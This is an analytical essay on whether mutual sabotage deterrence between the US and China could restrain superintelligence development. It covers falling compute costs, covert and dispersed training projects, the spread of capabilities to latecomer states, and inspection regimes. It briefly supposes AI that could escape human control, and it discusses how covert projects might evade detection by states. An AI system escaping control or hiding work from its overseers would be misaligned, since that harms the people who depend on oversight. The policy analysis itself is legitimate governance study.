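California and New York both use a threshold of 10^26 operations in their laws to define frontier models. A government that watched for rivals' training runs above the same threshold would have missed some of the best AI of 2026. Anthropic has argued since June for lowering the legal threshold to 10^25. By the arithmetic above, that tenfold cut would offset only 1.3 years of sixfold annual progress.

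Kaplan's disclosure covers only "most" models, so the strongest may have used more computation. In a discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the forum writer Vladimir Nesov considered a case in which Claude Fable 5.0 had taken 3 × 10^26 operations and methods discovered since were about three times as efficient. Matching it would then still take 10^26 operations, and matching its successor would take more. These figures are an outsider's guesses.

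OpenAI's data suggest that progress in pretraining has sped up. In November 2026 the company published how well thirteen of its models predicted a sample of OpenAI code that they had not seen. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The models' error, measured on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

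Multiplying the sixfold estimate by seven would be a mistake, because both more compute and better methods make a model predict text better, and the error rate alone doesn't show how much each contributed. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, part of the jump was a single delayed improvement, and the old pace might return. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's sample was small and reports Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve came from how OpenAI measured it.

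Anthropic's figures make a pure measurement error less likely. 机器之心 reports that the models' error on Anthropic's own test fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.279 in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. Between April and November 2026 it fell from 0.250 to 0.225, or about 0.043 a year, including a model that Anthropic had not released. That is more than twice as fast as before, but far less than sevenfold. METR also found that gains in OpenAI's scores on a broad index of benchmarks had not sped up as much as its pretraining. Progress has probably accelerated, but these data cannot show how much faster the smallest dangerous project is shrinking.

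### Would progress stay this fast during a standoff?

All these rates come from an industry whose spending on compute was growing several-fold a year. A standoff might slow that growth. Researchers discover better algorithms by running experiments, and in Whitfill and colleagues' basic model, compute for experiments is the only input to discovery. Each improvement also makes the next one harder to find, so if compute grew half as fast, algorithms would eventually improve half as fast too. If compute stopped growing, algorithmic progress would slow towards a halt.

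A second version of their model includes researchers. Growth in algorithmic efficiency then settles at

0.95 × (0.33 × growth in experimental compute + 0.67 × growth in researchers),

where all the growth rates are logarithmic and the numbers come from an earlier estimate for OpenAI. Suppose a standoff froze experimental compute but research staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's has. Algorithms would improve about 1.35-fold a year. The table compares this with the measured rates.

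| Yearly algorithmic progress | Chips for the example run after two years | How long a hundredfold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.35-fold (compute frozen) | 17,600 | 15 years |
| Threefold | 3,550 | 4.2 years |
| Sixfold | 900 | 2.6 years |

The top row is probably too optimistic. With compute growing fourfold a year, the same formula gives only about twofold progress, less than the 3.5-fold Whitfill and colleagues estimate for recent years. The formula also counts only human researchers. If AI agents can do the work, research labour could grow much faster than any company could hire people. Whitfill and colleagues say their basic model excludes the possibility of software improving itself without more hardware, which is what MAIM is meant to prevent.

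MAIM's supporters propose that rivals attack an intelligence recursion but leave other AI work alone. Companies could therefore keep buying chips, and people could keep using AI to improve algorithms, so the standoff would only slightly slow the erosion of the threat. To gain the extra decade shown in the table, states would have to limit the chips available for research, which they could hardly do by threats alone.

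### Do the leaders keep their advantage?

Better algorithms help everyone who has chips, including the leaders. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an access effect, which lets more people reach a given capability, from a performance effect, which lets those with the most compute reach new ones. If a new method doubles what each chip can do, a group with a thousand chips gains the equivalent of another thousand, while a company with a million gains another million. The largest developers will therefore usually discover a dangerous capability first, and they can use their lead to prepare defences before it spreads.

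This is reassuring if the danger comes from falling behind a rival. A small project that reached last year's frontier would not dominate states with more advanced AI, which might also help those states find the project. But if any AI above a certain level could escape human control, it would make no difference that someone else had a better one. How long the world stayed safe would then depend on the access effect.

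A standoff suppresses much of the performance effect, because states in effect agree to keep their AI below a limit. The access effect continues, so smaller projects approach the limit while the leaders stay at it. The leaders would still have more chips and could run many more copies of permitted AI, for example to search for hidden projects. But the longer they stayed at the limit, the less their lead would protect them against a project that exceeded it, including one in a state outside the standoff.

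Small projects may not get the full benefit of new algorithms, because many methods help only at large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reviews experiments in which the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about 6 times as efficient as the design it replaced in runs of 10^15 operations and 28 times as efficient at 10^17. The researchers extrapolated this to about 91 times for runs of the size developers used when the Transformer appeared in 2017. In the same research, the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data accounted for 91% of the efficiency gains at the 2025 frontier. A covert project limited to small runs would have seen much less progress than the headline rates imply.

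In the worked example, this would matter little at first. After two years of sixfold annual progress, the run would still take about 2.8 × 10^24 operations, roughly nine times as many as GPT-3 took in 2020. After five years it would take about 10^22, but methods that need a large run would have lost much of their advantage long before the run became that small. Sixfold annual progress therefore probably cannot continue for many years at a fixed level of capability, and a standoff's margin might shrink quickly at first and then more slowly.

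Scale-dependent methods might also slow an intelligence recursion, because its AI researchers would test many ideas in small runs before trying them in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that these methods count against a rapid recursion but expects the effect to be small, given how AI companies probably measure progress.

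### A recursion needs more than one training run

Kaplan describes compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though single runs have become modest. Developers use it to run experiments, generate training data and do reinforcement learning. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure spending at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, renting 32,000 H100s for three months would cost about $140 million, less than 2% of that quarter's spending.

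A spy who looked only for the final run would miss nearly everything Anthropic was paying for. For a state that wants to prevent recursion, this is mostly good news, since the research needs far more hardware than the resulting model. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

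METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that a company would buy more compute for its researchers if they became more productive, and that accounting for this brings AI's share below half. This result strengthens the case for rules that restrict research compute.

In this model, a covert project with the same researchers as a leading company but 1% of its compute would advance at about an eighth of the company's speed. If the researchers were AIs running on the same chips, the project would also have only 1% of the labour, and its speed would fall to a hundredth of the company's. Even at that speed, a covert recursion could succeed if the open projects had stopped advancing, and it could save years by stealing methods that others had already found. It would also need fewer chips over time, because more efficient models let each AI researcher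 run on less hardware.

### Spreading a project over many sites

A large fleet of chips can be spread across several sites. Developers have usually trained a model in a single data centre because the chips must constantly exchange updates, which requires very fast connections. Clark, in *Import AI 398*, describes Streaming DiLoCo, a Google DeepMind method that needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a while before sharing its updates. The sites share updates for one part of the model at a time, keep training while they do so, and compress the updates heavily.

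DeepMind's results were good, but they came from small models with up to 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the researchers used simulations for sizes up to 100 billion. Frontier models are probably much larger, and the method might not work as well across dozens of sites as across a few. But reinforcement learning is easier to spread out than pretraining, since a model can practise tasks at one site while exchanging little data with the others. As developers put more of their compute into reinforcement learning, they have less need for a single giant building.

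Clark imagines models growing across a thousand or more distant computers, undetected by government systems designed to monitor large data centres. For the moment, dispersal would protect a project better from missiles than from detection. If a developer divided the example's 32,000 chips among forty sites, each would hold 800 and use about one megawatt, and destroying one would remove a fortieth of the project. The developer would still have to buy 32,000 chips and employ people at forty sites, any of whom a foreign agency might recruit. Malware that entered through the shared software could still reach every site. Dispersal is more worrying when combined with better algorithms. If they reduced the project's needs to 900 chips, each of the forty sites would hold about 22, which would fit in three servers.

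### How large could a covert project be?

The AI Futures Project, which proposed Plan A, has published some of the most detailed estimates of how many chips a government could hide. The estimates differ widely because they describe different things. In *Introducing Plan A*, the project expects inspectors to trace 98.5% of existing chips, since most are in giant data centres and customer records lead to many of the rest. The scenario assumes that the world will have the equivalent of about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029, so the untraced 1.5% would be equivalent to about 3 million. That figure includes all missing chips, not only those hidden by a government.

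The project makes a narrower estimate of how many chips China could secretly divert if it began a year before the deal, acted competently, and left the United States without unambiguous evidence of a violation. The range is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute, or 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents out of 200 million. The median is 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers the covert project later. In the scenario branch that follows a covert project, that project has only about 500,000.

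Even the smallest of these numbers is large compared with the worked example. With 500,000 H100s, a covert project could finish a run of 10^26 operations in under a week. Plan A still expects such a project to progress slowly, because its chips would equal only about half a percent of the roughly 100 million that legal projects devote to AI research. By Tadepalli's formula, a project with that share of the compute and equally good researchers would advance at about an eleventh of the speed. Plan A's forecast depends on the claim that a hidden project would have enough compute for training but too little for research.

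The weak point is that algorithmic ideas leak. Plan A makes algorithmic advances public on the assumption that inspectors will be watching every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. It would therefore have legal AI improve mostly by adding chips, which a covert project cannot copy, even though the added chips could make a later breakdown worse. After Kaplan's disclosure, backslashN asked whether unmonitored clusters were already close to dangerous. Another commenter concluded, more modestly, that covert projects are easier than Plan A assumed, so a pause could not last as long. That seems right if Plan A had not already accounted for what Kaplan disclosed. But how much shorter the pause would be depends on whether the hidden project must repeat the research or only apply the results, and Kaplan's numbers cover only the training runs.

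These estimates all assume a deal with auditors. In a standoff that relied on spies instead, each side could openly own tens of millions of chips. A government could devote part of an ordinary commercial fleet to recursion while the rest served customers, and the buildings would look no different from outside.

### Can rivals see what the chips are doing?

Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states could not observe one another's progress well enough for MAIM to work. Chips and data centres are the easiest to count, but advances in algorithms, model design and the use of data may matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials and AI developers with a model that cost much less than its American equivalents, which a government would not have predicted by counting DeepSeek's chips.

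OpenAI's models are a more precise example. By 机器之心's figures, GPT-4o and o1 were equally good at predicting text, so a spy who tested the underlying models would have thought them similar. But reinforcement learning had raised o1's score on Anthropic's version of a broad capabilities index from 127 to 142.5. Public releases are also an unreliable guide to what a lab has built. In August 2026, Anthropic had an internal model that predicted text almost as well as Fable 5.2, the best model it had released publicly by December.

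Arnold shares Abecassis's worry that a breakthrough could come too fast for anyone to respond. Arnold also objects that there are many laboratories to watch, with at least a dozen in America developing frontier models in 2025, some of them at several sites. Tracking algorithms would also require agents or malware deep inside a rival's companies, where spying to check on progress looks just like spying to steal it. The difference may hardly matter, because an agency that learned how a rival had cut its compute needs would also have learned how to cut its own country's. Close surveillance could therefore spread the methods that make projects small.

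Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI could help states verify each other's work in a more distant future, when development needs less compute and is less centralized. Arnold replies that these verification tools did not yet exist and might not arrive before progress had passed the critical thresholds. The time available depends on the rates above. With a hundredfold margin and sixfold progress per year, engineers would have to build the tools, and governments would have to agree to use them, in less than three years.

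Supporters of MAIM can fairly reply that poor visibility is a problem in any race for superintelligence, so it is no reason to prefer a race to MAIM. Two racing countries would also spy on each other, misread what they saw and perhaps attack. Hendrycks and Khoja already make the same argument about misjudged strikes and sudden breakthroughs. Arnold himself regards MAIM as a necessary starting point and wants states to track more signs of progress, including talent and energy use.

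The reply is weaker as a defence of a long standoff. A state that relies on deterrence has to know what its rival is doing, because it has committed itself to acting in time, while a state in a race can keep building without that knowledge. For some years, watching construction sites and chip shipments might be enough. Once a dangerous project could fit inside an ordinary data centre, the deterring state would need to know what the chips were running, which would be hard to find out reliably without the owner's cooperation.

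## What happens when other states catch up?

Mutual deterrence between the United States and China does not restrain a third country that both of them ignore. If India or France later became able to build superintelligence, deterrence would restrain it only if another state monitored its projects, could disable them and was willing to try.

The two powers might fail to stop a latecomer. Their intelligence agencies would have spent years studying each other's laboratories rather than those of a country like India. Each power might wait for the other to take the risk of acting, and the latecomer might be an ally of one of them or have its own nuclear weapons. A country that cannot sabotage anyone also has no say in where the two powers draw their line, so it would not be breaking any agreement by crossing it.

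A latecomer could end the standoff without finishing its project. According to a LessWrong post by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, countries that had agreed to a halt would probably try to sabotage an outsider's rush to build superintelligence. But if they had chips of their own and doubted that anyone could stop the outsider, they might abandon the halt and join the race.

### Who might the latecomers be?

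The most capable of the other states are the "middle powers", a term that AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* uses for advanced economies that have not yet committed to an AI strategy, including much of Europe, Japan, India and Canada. They have money and scientists, but few chips. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) puts European AI companies 6 to 12 months behind the frontier and finds that Europe hosts only 5% of the world's AI computing power.

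A long standoff would give other countries time to buy hardware. In Plan A, the proposed US-China slowdown, the United States would have 35% of the world's AI compute in 2040, China 20% and everyone else 45%, according to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Many countries would share that 45%, but a few of them together might match China.

Middle powers may care more about avoiding domination than about dominating anyone. Another Forethought essay advises them to use America's need for their help against China to bargain for a superintelligence built to refuse to crush them. Chatham House, the British policy institute, suggests a middle power could make itself indispensable in one part of the AI supply chain. Both strategies work best while the superpowers are competing. In a standoff, the United States would need less help, and an ally that no longer trusted American protection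 would have more reason to build its own AI.

Russia is in a different position because it has a weak AI industry but thousands of nuclear warheads. The danger is less that it builds superintelligence than that it attacks another state that might. Hendrycks and Khoja think such a state might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' AI or stealing their best models. Russia has little AI to lose in an exchange of sabotage, so only other kinds of threat could restrain it. A standoff might reassure Russia as long as nobody was racing. MAIM's proponents foresee the standoff ending in a joint project of the leading states, which could alarm Russia again if the partners left it out.

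Some small states matter because they host AI data centres. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) shows a model of the Stargate data centre under construction in Abu Dhabi. A host like the United Arab Emirates would struggle to develop superintelligence alone, but it could seize foreign-owned chips in a crisis or rent them to a customer whose work nobody else could see. Hosting also makes a country a target, as when Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in the Emirates.

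Criminal and terrorist groups have no cities or industries for a rival to threaten, so deterrence hardly applies to them. They are also the poorest latecomers and would probably be the last to reach superintelligence, but they can do serious harm long before that. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which a freely downloadable model cheaply turned published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates.

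### When could a latecomer afford it?

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a dangerous AI project costs $1 billion today and that a latecomer can spend $10 million. The cost has to fall a hundredfold. If it falls by a factor of *g* each year, the latecomer must wait

ln 100 / ln *g* years.

That is about 2.2 years if the cost falls eightfold a year and 3.3 years if it falls fourfold. Sixfold and threefold annual algorithmic progress would produce roughly these rates when combined with chips that deliver 30% to 40% more computing per dollar each year. The table repeats the calculation for other budgets.

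| Latecomer's budget | Wait if cost falls eightfold a year | Wait if cost falls fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | None | None |
| $100 million | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |
| $10 million | 2.2 years | 3.3 years |
| $1 million | 3.3 years | 5.0 years |

A shortage of money delays a latecomer less than one might expect. A latecomer with a thousandth of the necessary money waits only three to five years, and sanctions that halved a latecomer's budget would add four to six months. Slowing the fall in cost would cause a much longer delay. If the cost only halved each year, the latecomer with $10 million would wait 6.6 years.

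The starting cost is invented, and nobody knows the real one. The example also assumes that the latecomer learns of every improvement soon after someone makes it. If it had to rediscover the methods itself, it would pay for years of experiments, which cost the leading companies far more than their final training runs.

### How far behind are the followers?

The best evidence on how quickly capabilities spread comes from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot put the weights of its flagship model on Hugging Face, a public repository, so that others could run the model independently.

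For each open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the release of its weights and the first day that a publicly available proprietary model had scored as well on a broad index of tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind by 3 December because 29 more days had passed. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier flagship releases also trailed by about two to six months, including 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025.

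Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its own index since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at 4.4 months, measured by the length of task an AI can complete. By Mozilla's figures, open models were also improving faster, doubling their task length every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. That seems unlikely, because much of the open developers' speed comes from following work that the leaders have already done.

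The true gap is probably wider than these figures. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. A model can score higher on a public test if its training data included the questions, whether deliberately or by accident. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

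Even a ten-month lag is short compared with a standoff meant to last for years. If the leaders stopped at some level of capability, followers a few months behind could soon reach it too.

### Why is it easier to copy than to lead?

The leading state has to pay for the ideas that fail along the way. A state that follows knows that the goal is possible and roughly how the leader reached it, so it can skip most of those failures. It can read the leader's papers, hire the leader's former staff, train its own model on the outputs of the leader's models, or steal the leader's model weights. It can also wait for hardware to become cheaper.

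Running a published model costs even less. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls the model "3T-class", which presumably means about 3 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights would fill the memory of 38 H100 chips, which would cost a little over $1.1 million at $30,000 each. Those chips would run one copy of a model that ranked second on another index when it was released. Willison (2026) wrote in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that no open-weight model had previously scored so highly against the frontier.

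A latecomer cannot copy superintelligence, however, if nobody has built it. Once it reached the point where the leaders had stopped, it would have to do original research with less money and fewer chips. This makes a standoff safer and the short lags less alarming. But it depends on where the leaders stop. If permitted AI could already do most AI research, a latecomer that downloaded or stole it could use it to do the remaining research. The latecomer would have more to discover by itself if the leaders stopped well before AI research could be automated.

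### How did nuclear weapons spread?

The American nuclear monopoly lasted roughly four years, as TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* notes. Spies helped end it by supplying the American design that the Soviet Union followed for its first bomb, tested in 1949. Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade or so.

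The spread turned out to be much slower. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, counts nine nuclear-armed states: the five above and India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them. Other countries, such as Germany and Japan, could probably have built nuclear weapons but chose not to.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, they gained access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament. American protection also gave allies less reason to build a bomb, and American pressure helped stop programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced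 its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

AI could spread faster than nuclear weapons have. Enriching uranium is still slow and expensive after eighty years, while the cost of a given AI capability falls several-fold each year. Trained models can also be downloaded, unlike plutonium. The Non-Proliferation Treaty relied on a fairly clear difference between a civilian power reactor and a bomb, which inspectors could check. But the chips that run a country's businesses can also run AI research, so a state could accumulate most of what it needed without deciding to build anything dangerous.

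Hardware is the main reason to expect superintelligence to spread more slowly. Poor and isolated countries have learned to enrich uranium, but the most advanced chips still depend on a handful of companies. Many governments might also decide against building superintelligence, as many did with nuclear weapons. Governments that expected to lose control of it would have especially little reason to build it.

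Slowing the spread of nuclear weapons was good enough because a ninth nuclear power did not decide the fate of the other eight. The first latecomer to build superintelligence might dominate everyone or lose control of its AI. A regime that failed four times in half a century would be a remarkable success at containing nuclear weapons, but the same record could be catastrophic with superintelligence.

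The treaty is also under strain. Its 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without agreement, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* reports that the United States insisted on criticising Iran in the final document. Iran refused to accept this and objected that the drafters had removed a passage condemning the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected facilities. The attacks were meant to prevent proliferation, but they divided the members of a treaty that had helped to prevent it. Governments asked to open their data centres to inspectors would have reason to worry that inspection would not protect them from attack.

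### Could the two leading powers police everyone else?

The simplest response is for the United States and China to extend their threats to all other states. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, requires a halt to cover all countries, because otherwise less cautious ones would continue development. It argues that American and Chinese participation would be enough to bring other potential developers into the agreement or suppress their work.

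The Cold War provides some encouragement. Washington and Moscow negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty together while pointing missiles at each other. In August 1977 the Soviet Union warned the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert. American satellites confirmed the preparations. After several governments protested, South Africa called off the test, but it still went on to build its bombs in secret.

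The superpowers failed to stop China from getting the bomb, and each saw some use in a China that troubled the other. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson describe in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000) how Kennedy had an envoy sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about action against China's nuclear programme in 1963. Khrushchev showed no interest, although he had already fallen out with Beijing, and China tested its first bomb the following year. When Soviet officials raised the idea of attacking Chinese nuclear sites in 1969, Washington discouraged them.

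Joint policing therefore seems most likely to work against a country that neither power wants to protect. A project in France or Japan would be much harder to stop. China might doubt that the United States would stop an ally, and the United States could hardly accept a Chinese attack on one. France also has nuclear weapons, so a strike on its data centres could start the kind of war the standoff was supposed to prevent.

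Forethought describes a harder version of this problem under Plan A, in which each power's data centres stand where the other can destroy them. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres would presumably be within reach of the United States and some within reach of China. The United States would then need China, its main rival, to help destroy all of Europe's computing power, and China and Europe might instead launch an intelligence explosion together.

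In a looser standoff without such an arrangement, the United States might be able to reach every European site. It would still depend on China, because China would gain from staying out if the United States used up its best cyberweapons and much of its goodwill on stopping Europe. Both powers could foresee this. The more states near the frontier, the more often one power would have to choose between trusting its rival and acting alone.

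### Would controls on chips and information hold?

A government that cannot deter a latecomer can try to keep it from acquiring the hardware it needs. The MIRI team's post proposes that a coalition including the United States, China and their close allies deny outsiders advanced chips and the machines for making them. It points out that the supply depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of them, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the equipment that prints their smallest features. Chips that outsiders already owned would gradually wear out or become obsolete.

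The length of the delay depends on how complete the controls are. If a latecomer could still buy smuggled chips at three times the normal price, the delay would be only about six to ten months, based on the earlier example. If it could get no chips at all, it would have to build its own chip industry, which China has spent years trying to do. Complete denial is plausible against North Korea or a terrorist group, but not against the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea or Japan, because they provide essential parts of the supply chain and the controls would need their help.

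The post therefore pairs denial with rewards. Countries that joined could use the coalition's computers for safe purposes, and poorer ones would receive technical help. Those that stayed out would face import bans on their AI services, then sanctions and eventually sabotage. The post cites North Korea and Iran as precedents for this treatment, but North Korea got its bomb despite the sanctions. The team also concedes that outsiders' research could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in chips, though it expects this to take a country with little computing power many years.

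Information is harder to contain than hardware. The post proposes banning people in member states from funding, teaching or publishing dangerous research anywhere, and threatening to arrest researchers who move abroad to continue it. Forethought suggests that legal projects favour algorithms that work only at large scale, and design software and chips together so that stolen software runs badly on other machines. These measures are meant to slow the fall in costs for latecomers, because the speed of that fall matters more than the size of their budgets.

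The most obvious way for other states to catch up is to use open-weight models, and the two leading powers could close this route themselves, since the strongest of these models come from companies in China and the United States. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Moonshot took a milder step with Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing hacking material from its training data before the release, which the company says made the model less skilled at hacking (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). No later agreement could recall the released weights, because anyone may already have a copy.

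### What if latecomers join the standoff?

The two powers could also accept that others will catch up and treat each of them as a full participant, able to sabotage and subject to sabotage. One advantage, which discussions of a two-sided standoff miss, is that a forbidden project is less likely to survive when more states are watching for it. If each rival had an independent 50% chance of finding and disabling it, a project with one rival would escape half the time, and a project with four rivals about 6% of the time. An alliance between two members would also be less likely to shield a project from all the others.

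More states can also make more mistakes. Suppose each has a 1% chance per year of attacking a harmless data centre because of a false alarm. Two states would have an 82% chance of getting through a decade without such an attack, and five states about 60%. Both figures assume that states make mistakes independently, which is crude, since allies share intelligence and several governments could act on the same false report. Still, adding states makes cheating harder and accidents more common, and which effect matters more depends on how good inspection is.

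Attribution also becomes harder. When a Chinese data centre fails in a two-sided standoff, China has one obvious suspect. With five participants, it may blame the wrong one, or a weak state might sabotage one superpower hoping it would retaliate against the other. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that denial works even when nobody knows who carried it out. Anonymous sabotage does still damage the project, but the crisis that follows depends on whom the victim blames.

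Admitting latecomers to a system of mutual deterrence makes most sense for middle powers with large, visible AI industries that they would hate to lose. Membership would do little about a state such as Russia, which can threaten others but has few AI projects for them to sabotage in return, or about terrorist groups, which no one can invite into such a system.

### Could a shared institution do better?

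The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a proposal aimed first at European governments, combines a wider standoff with an international organisation. The organisation would gather most of the world's frontier computing into a few remote, monitored sites, develop advanced AI there and let members use it for approved purposes. Quotas would give populous countries a larger share of computing over time, which might make joining more attractive than catching up alone.

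Members would keep the means to stop the organisation and one another. A minority (30% is the suggested example) could switch off computing it considered dangerous, and any state strong enough could attack a site as a last resort. This would partly solve the three-party problem. With three members holding equal votes, each could shut down a project alone. With ten, the United States would need two partners, but neither would have to be China. But the same minority could also switch off a safe project to extract concessions, and the switches would have to keep working even if the state hosting the chips tried to disable them.

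Concentrating computing power addresses large projects better than small ones, because the organisation's monopoly would have to cover ever smaller groups of chips as algorithms improved. The MIRI team's draft agreement has the same problem, and would let its technical body tighten the limits immediately, for 30 days at a time, unless the members' council objected.

Getting the United States to join may be the largest obstacle, since it has the most computing power to give up. Under the proposed strategy, European states would start with a small coalition, strengthen French and British nuclear forces, and announce in advance that they might act against dangerous AI projects outside a common framework. Washington might see this as a reason to cooperate, or as blackmail by its allies. The proposal expresses uncertainty about whether this approach would do more good than harm.

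It takes the European Coal and Steel Community as its model for speed. France proposed the Community in May 1950, and it began work 26 or 27 months later, in the summer of 1952. The latecomer with $10 million would need about the same amount of time if costs fell eightfold a year. The Community had only six founding members, all friendly to the United States, and none had to hand over anything it believed could decide the balance of world power.

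## Can the standoff lead to a verified agreement?

The United States and China would have to agree on limits that each could check before any plan for restraining the rest of the world could get far. Supporters of MAIM expect the threat of sabotage to make governments accept inspection, which would let states enforce limits they would otherwise have to take on trust. Hendrycks and Khoja describe the tools of deterrence as "scaffolding" for enforceable agreements.

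### Which comes first, the threat or the inspection?

Abecassis thinks this argument is circular. In his essay for MIRI, he points out that a state can threaten to sabotage a project for crossing a red line only if it can see when the project crosses it. An intelligence recursion happens in software, in buildings that look the same from outside whatever their chips are doing. The state would need inspectors to monitor that line, but it was relying on the threat to get them in.

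He considers one way out, in which the state threatens something it can already see, such as the rival's ordinary AI services or assets unrelated to AI, until the rival accepts inspection. He thinks such a threat would be unprecedented, and governments have good reason to resist blackmail. The inspecting state would also have to distrust much of what it learned, since a government that admitted inspectors under threat would try to control what they saw.

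Hendrycks and Khoja would start with spying instead. Security at most AI companies was very lax when they wrote in 2025, so deterrence can begin with what each state finds out for itself, and inspection can come later. This breaks the circle if spying can support a first threat, even if it cannot enforce a treaty. Patchy intelligence may even help at this stage. A government with nothing to hide would worry about a mistaken attack and could remove that worry by opening its data centres. But a government hiding a recursion would refuse, and so might an innocent one with other secrets to protect. The state making the threat would then have to decide what a refusal meant.

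Abecassis's solution is to draw the red line earlier, at chip production or the concentration of chips in data centres. A state can watch factories and large construction sites from outside, so its threat could work before any inspector arrived. Hendrycks and Khoja expect transparency to make earlier lines possible, whereas Abecassis would begin with them. Beginning there avoids the circularity but requires much more of each government at the start, because both countries already have large data centres and would have to stop building more, including those meant for harmless work.

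Abecassis suggests combining threats with inducements and credible promises to share benefits. Chinese officials asked for an end to American export controls at the 2024 talks in Geneva, so the United States already has something to offer. It could sell China more chips on condition that inspectors can see where they go. American hawks would object that the deal helps a rival, but it would not require anyone to detect a recursion first.

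### Why states rarely agree to inspection

Even a government that wants an agreement may find inspection too dangerous. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though arms races are expensive and both sides would usually be better off with the same balance of power at a lower cost. They think the main obstacle is that inspection reveals too much. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it. Without this danger, a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere, so fear of cheating cannot fully explain why agreements are rare.

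Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that monitors it. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, the first state will keep to a deal if

[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ × *G* − *k*.

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the monitoring state detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the value the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war, which is the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance. *G* is what the cheater would gain from its new weapons compared with being caught and punished, and *k* is the cost of the effort. The left side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

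With invented values of 10% for λ, 10 for *S*, 1 for *k* and 50 for *G*, the monitoring state has to detect cheating at least 33% of the time. If the prize, *G*, doubles to 100, the minimum rises to 89%. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. There is also a maximum, the security requirement. Above it, inspection would reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it had learned than keep the deal. If the maximum were 70%, the two states could make a deal over the smaller prize but not over the larger one.

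Superintelligence would be an enormous prize, and a recursion might succeed quickly, so an AI deal would require a great deal of transparency. But Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With good enough monitoring, the inspecting state could respond to cheating at least as well as it could have without a deal, and in the meantime both sides would save the cost of competing. The proof assumes that the inspecting state learns of cheating almost at once. For AI, it suggests that the size of the prize matters less than whether engineers can design inspections that detect cheating quickly and reveal little else.

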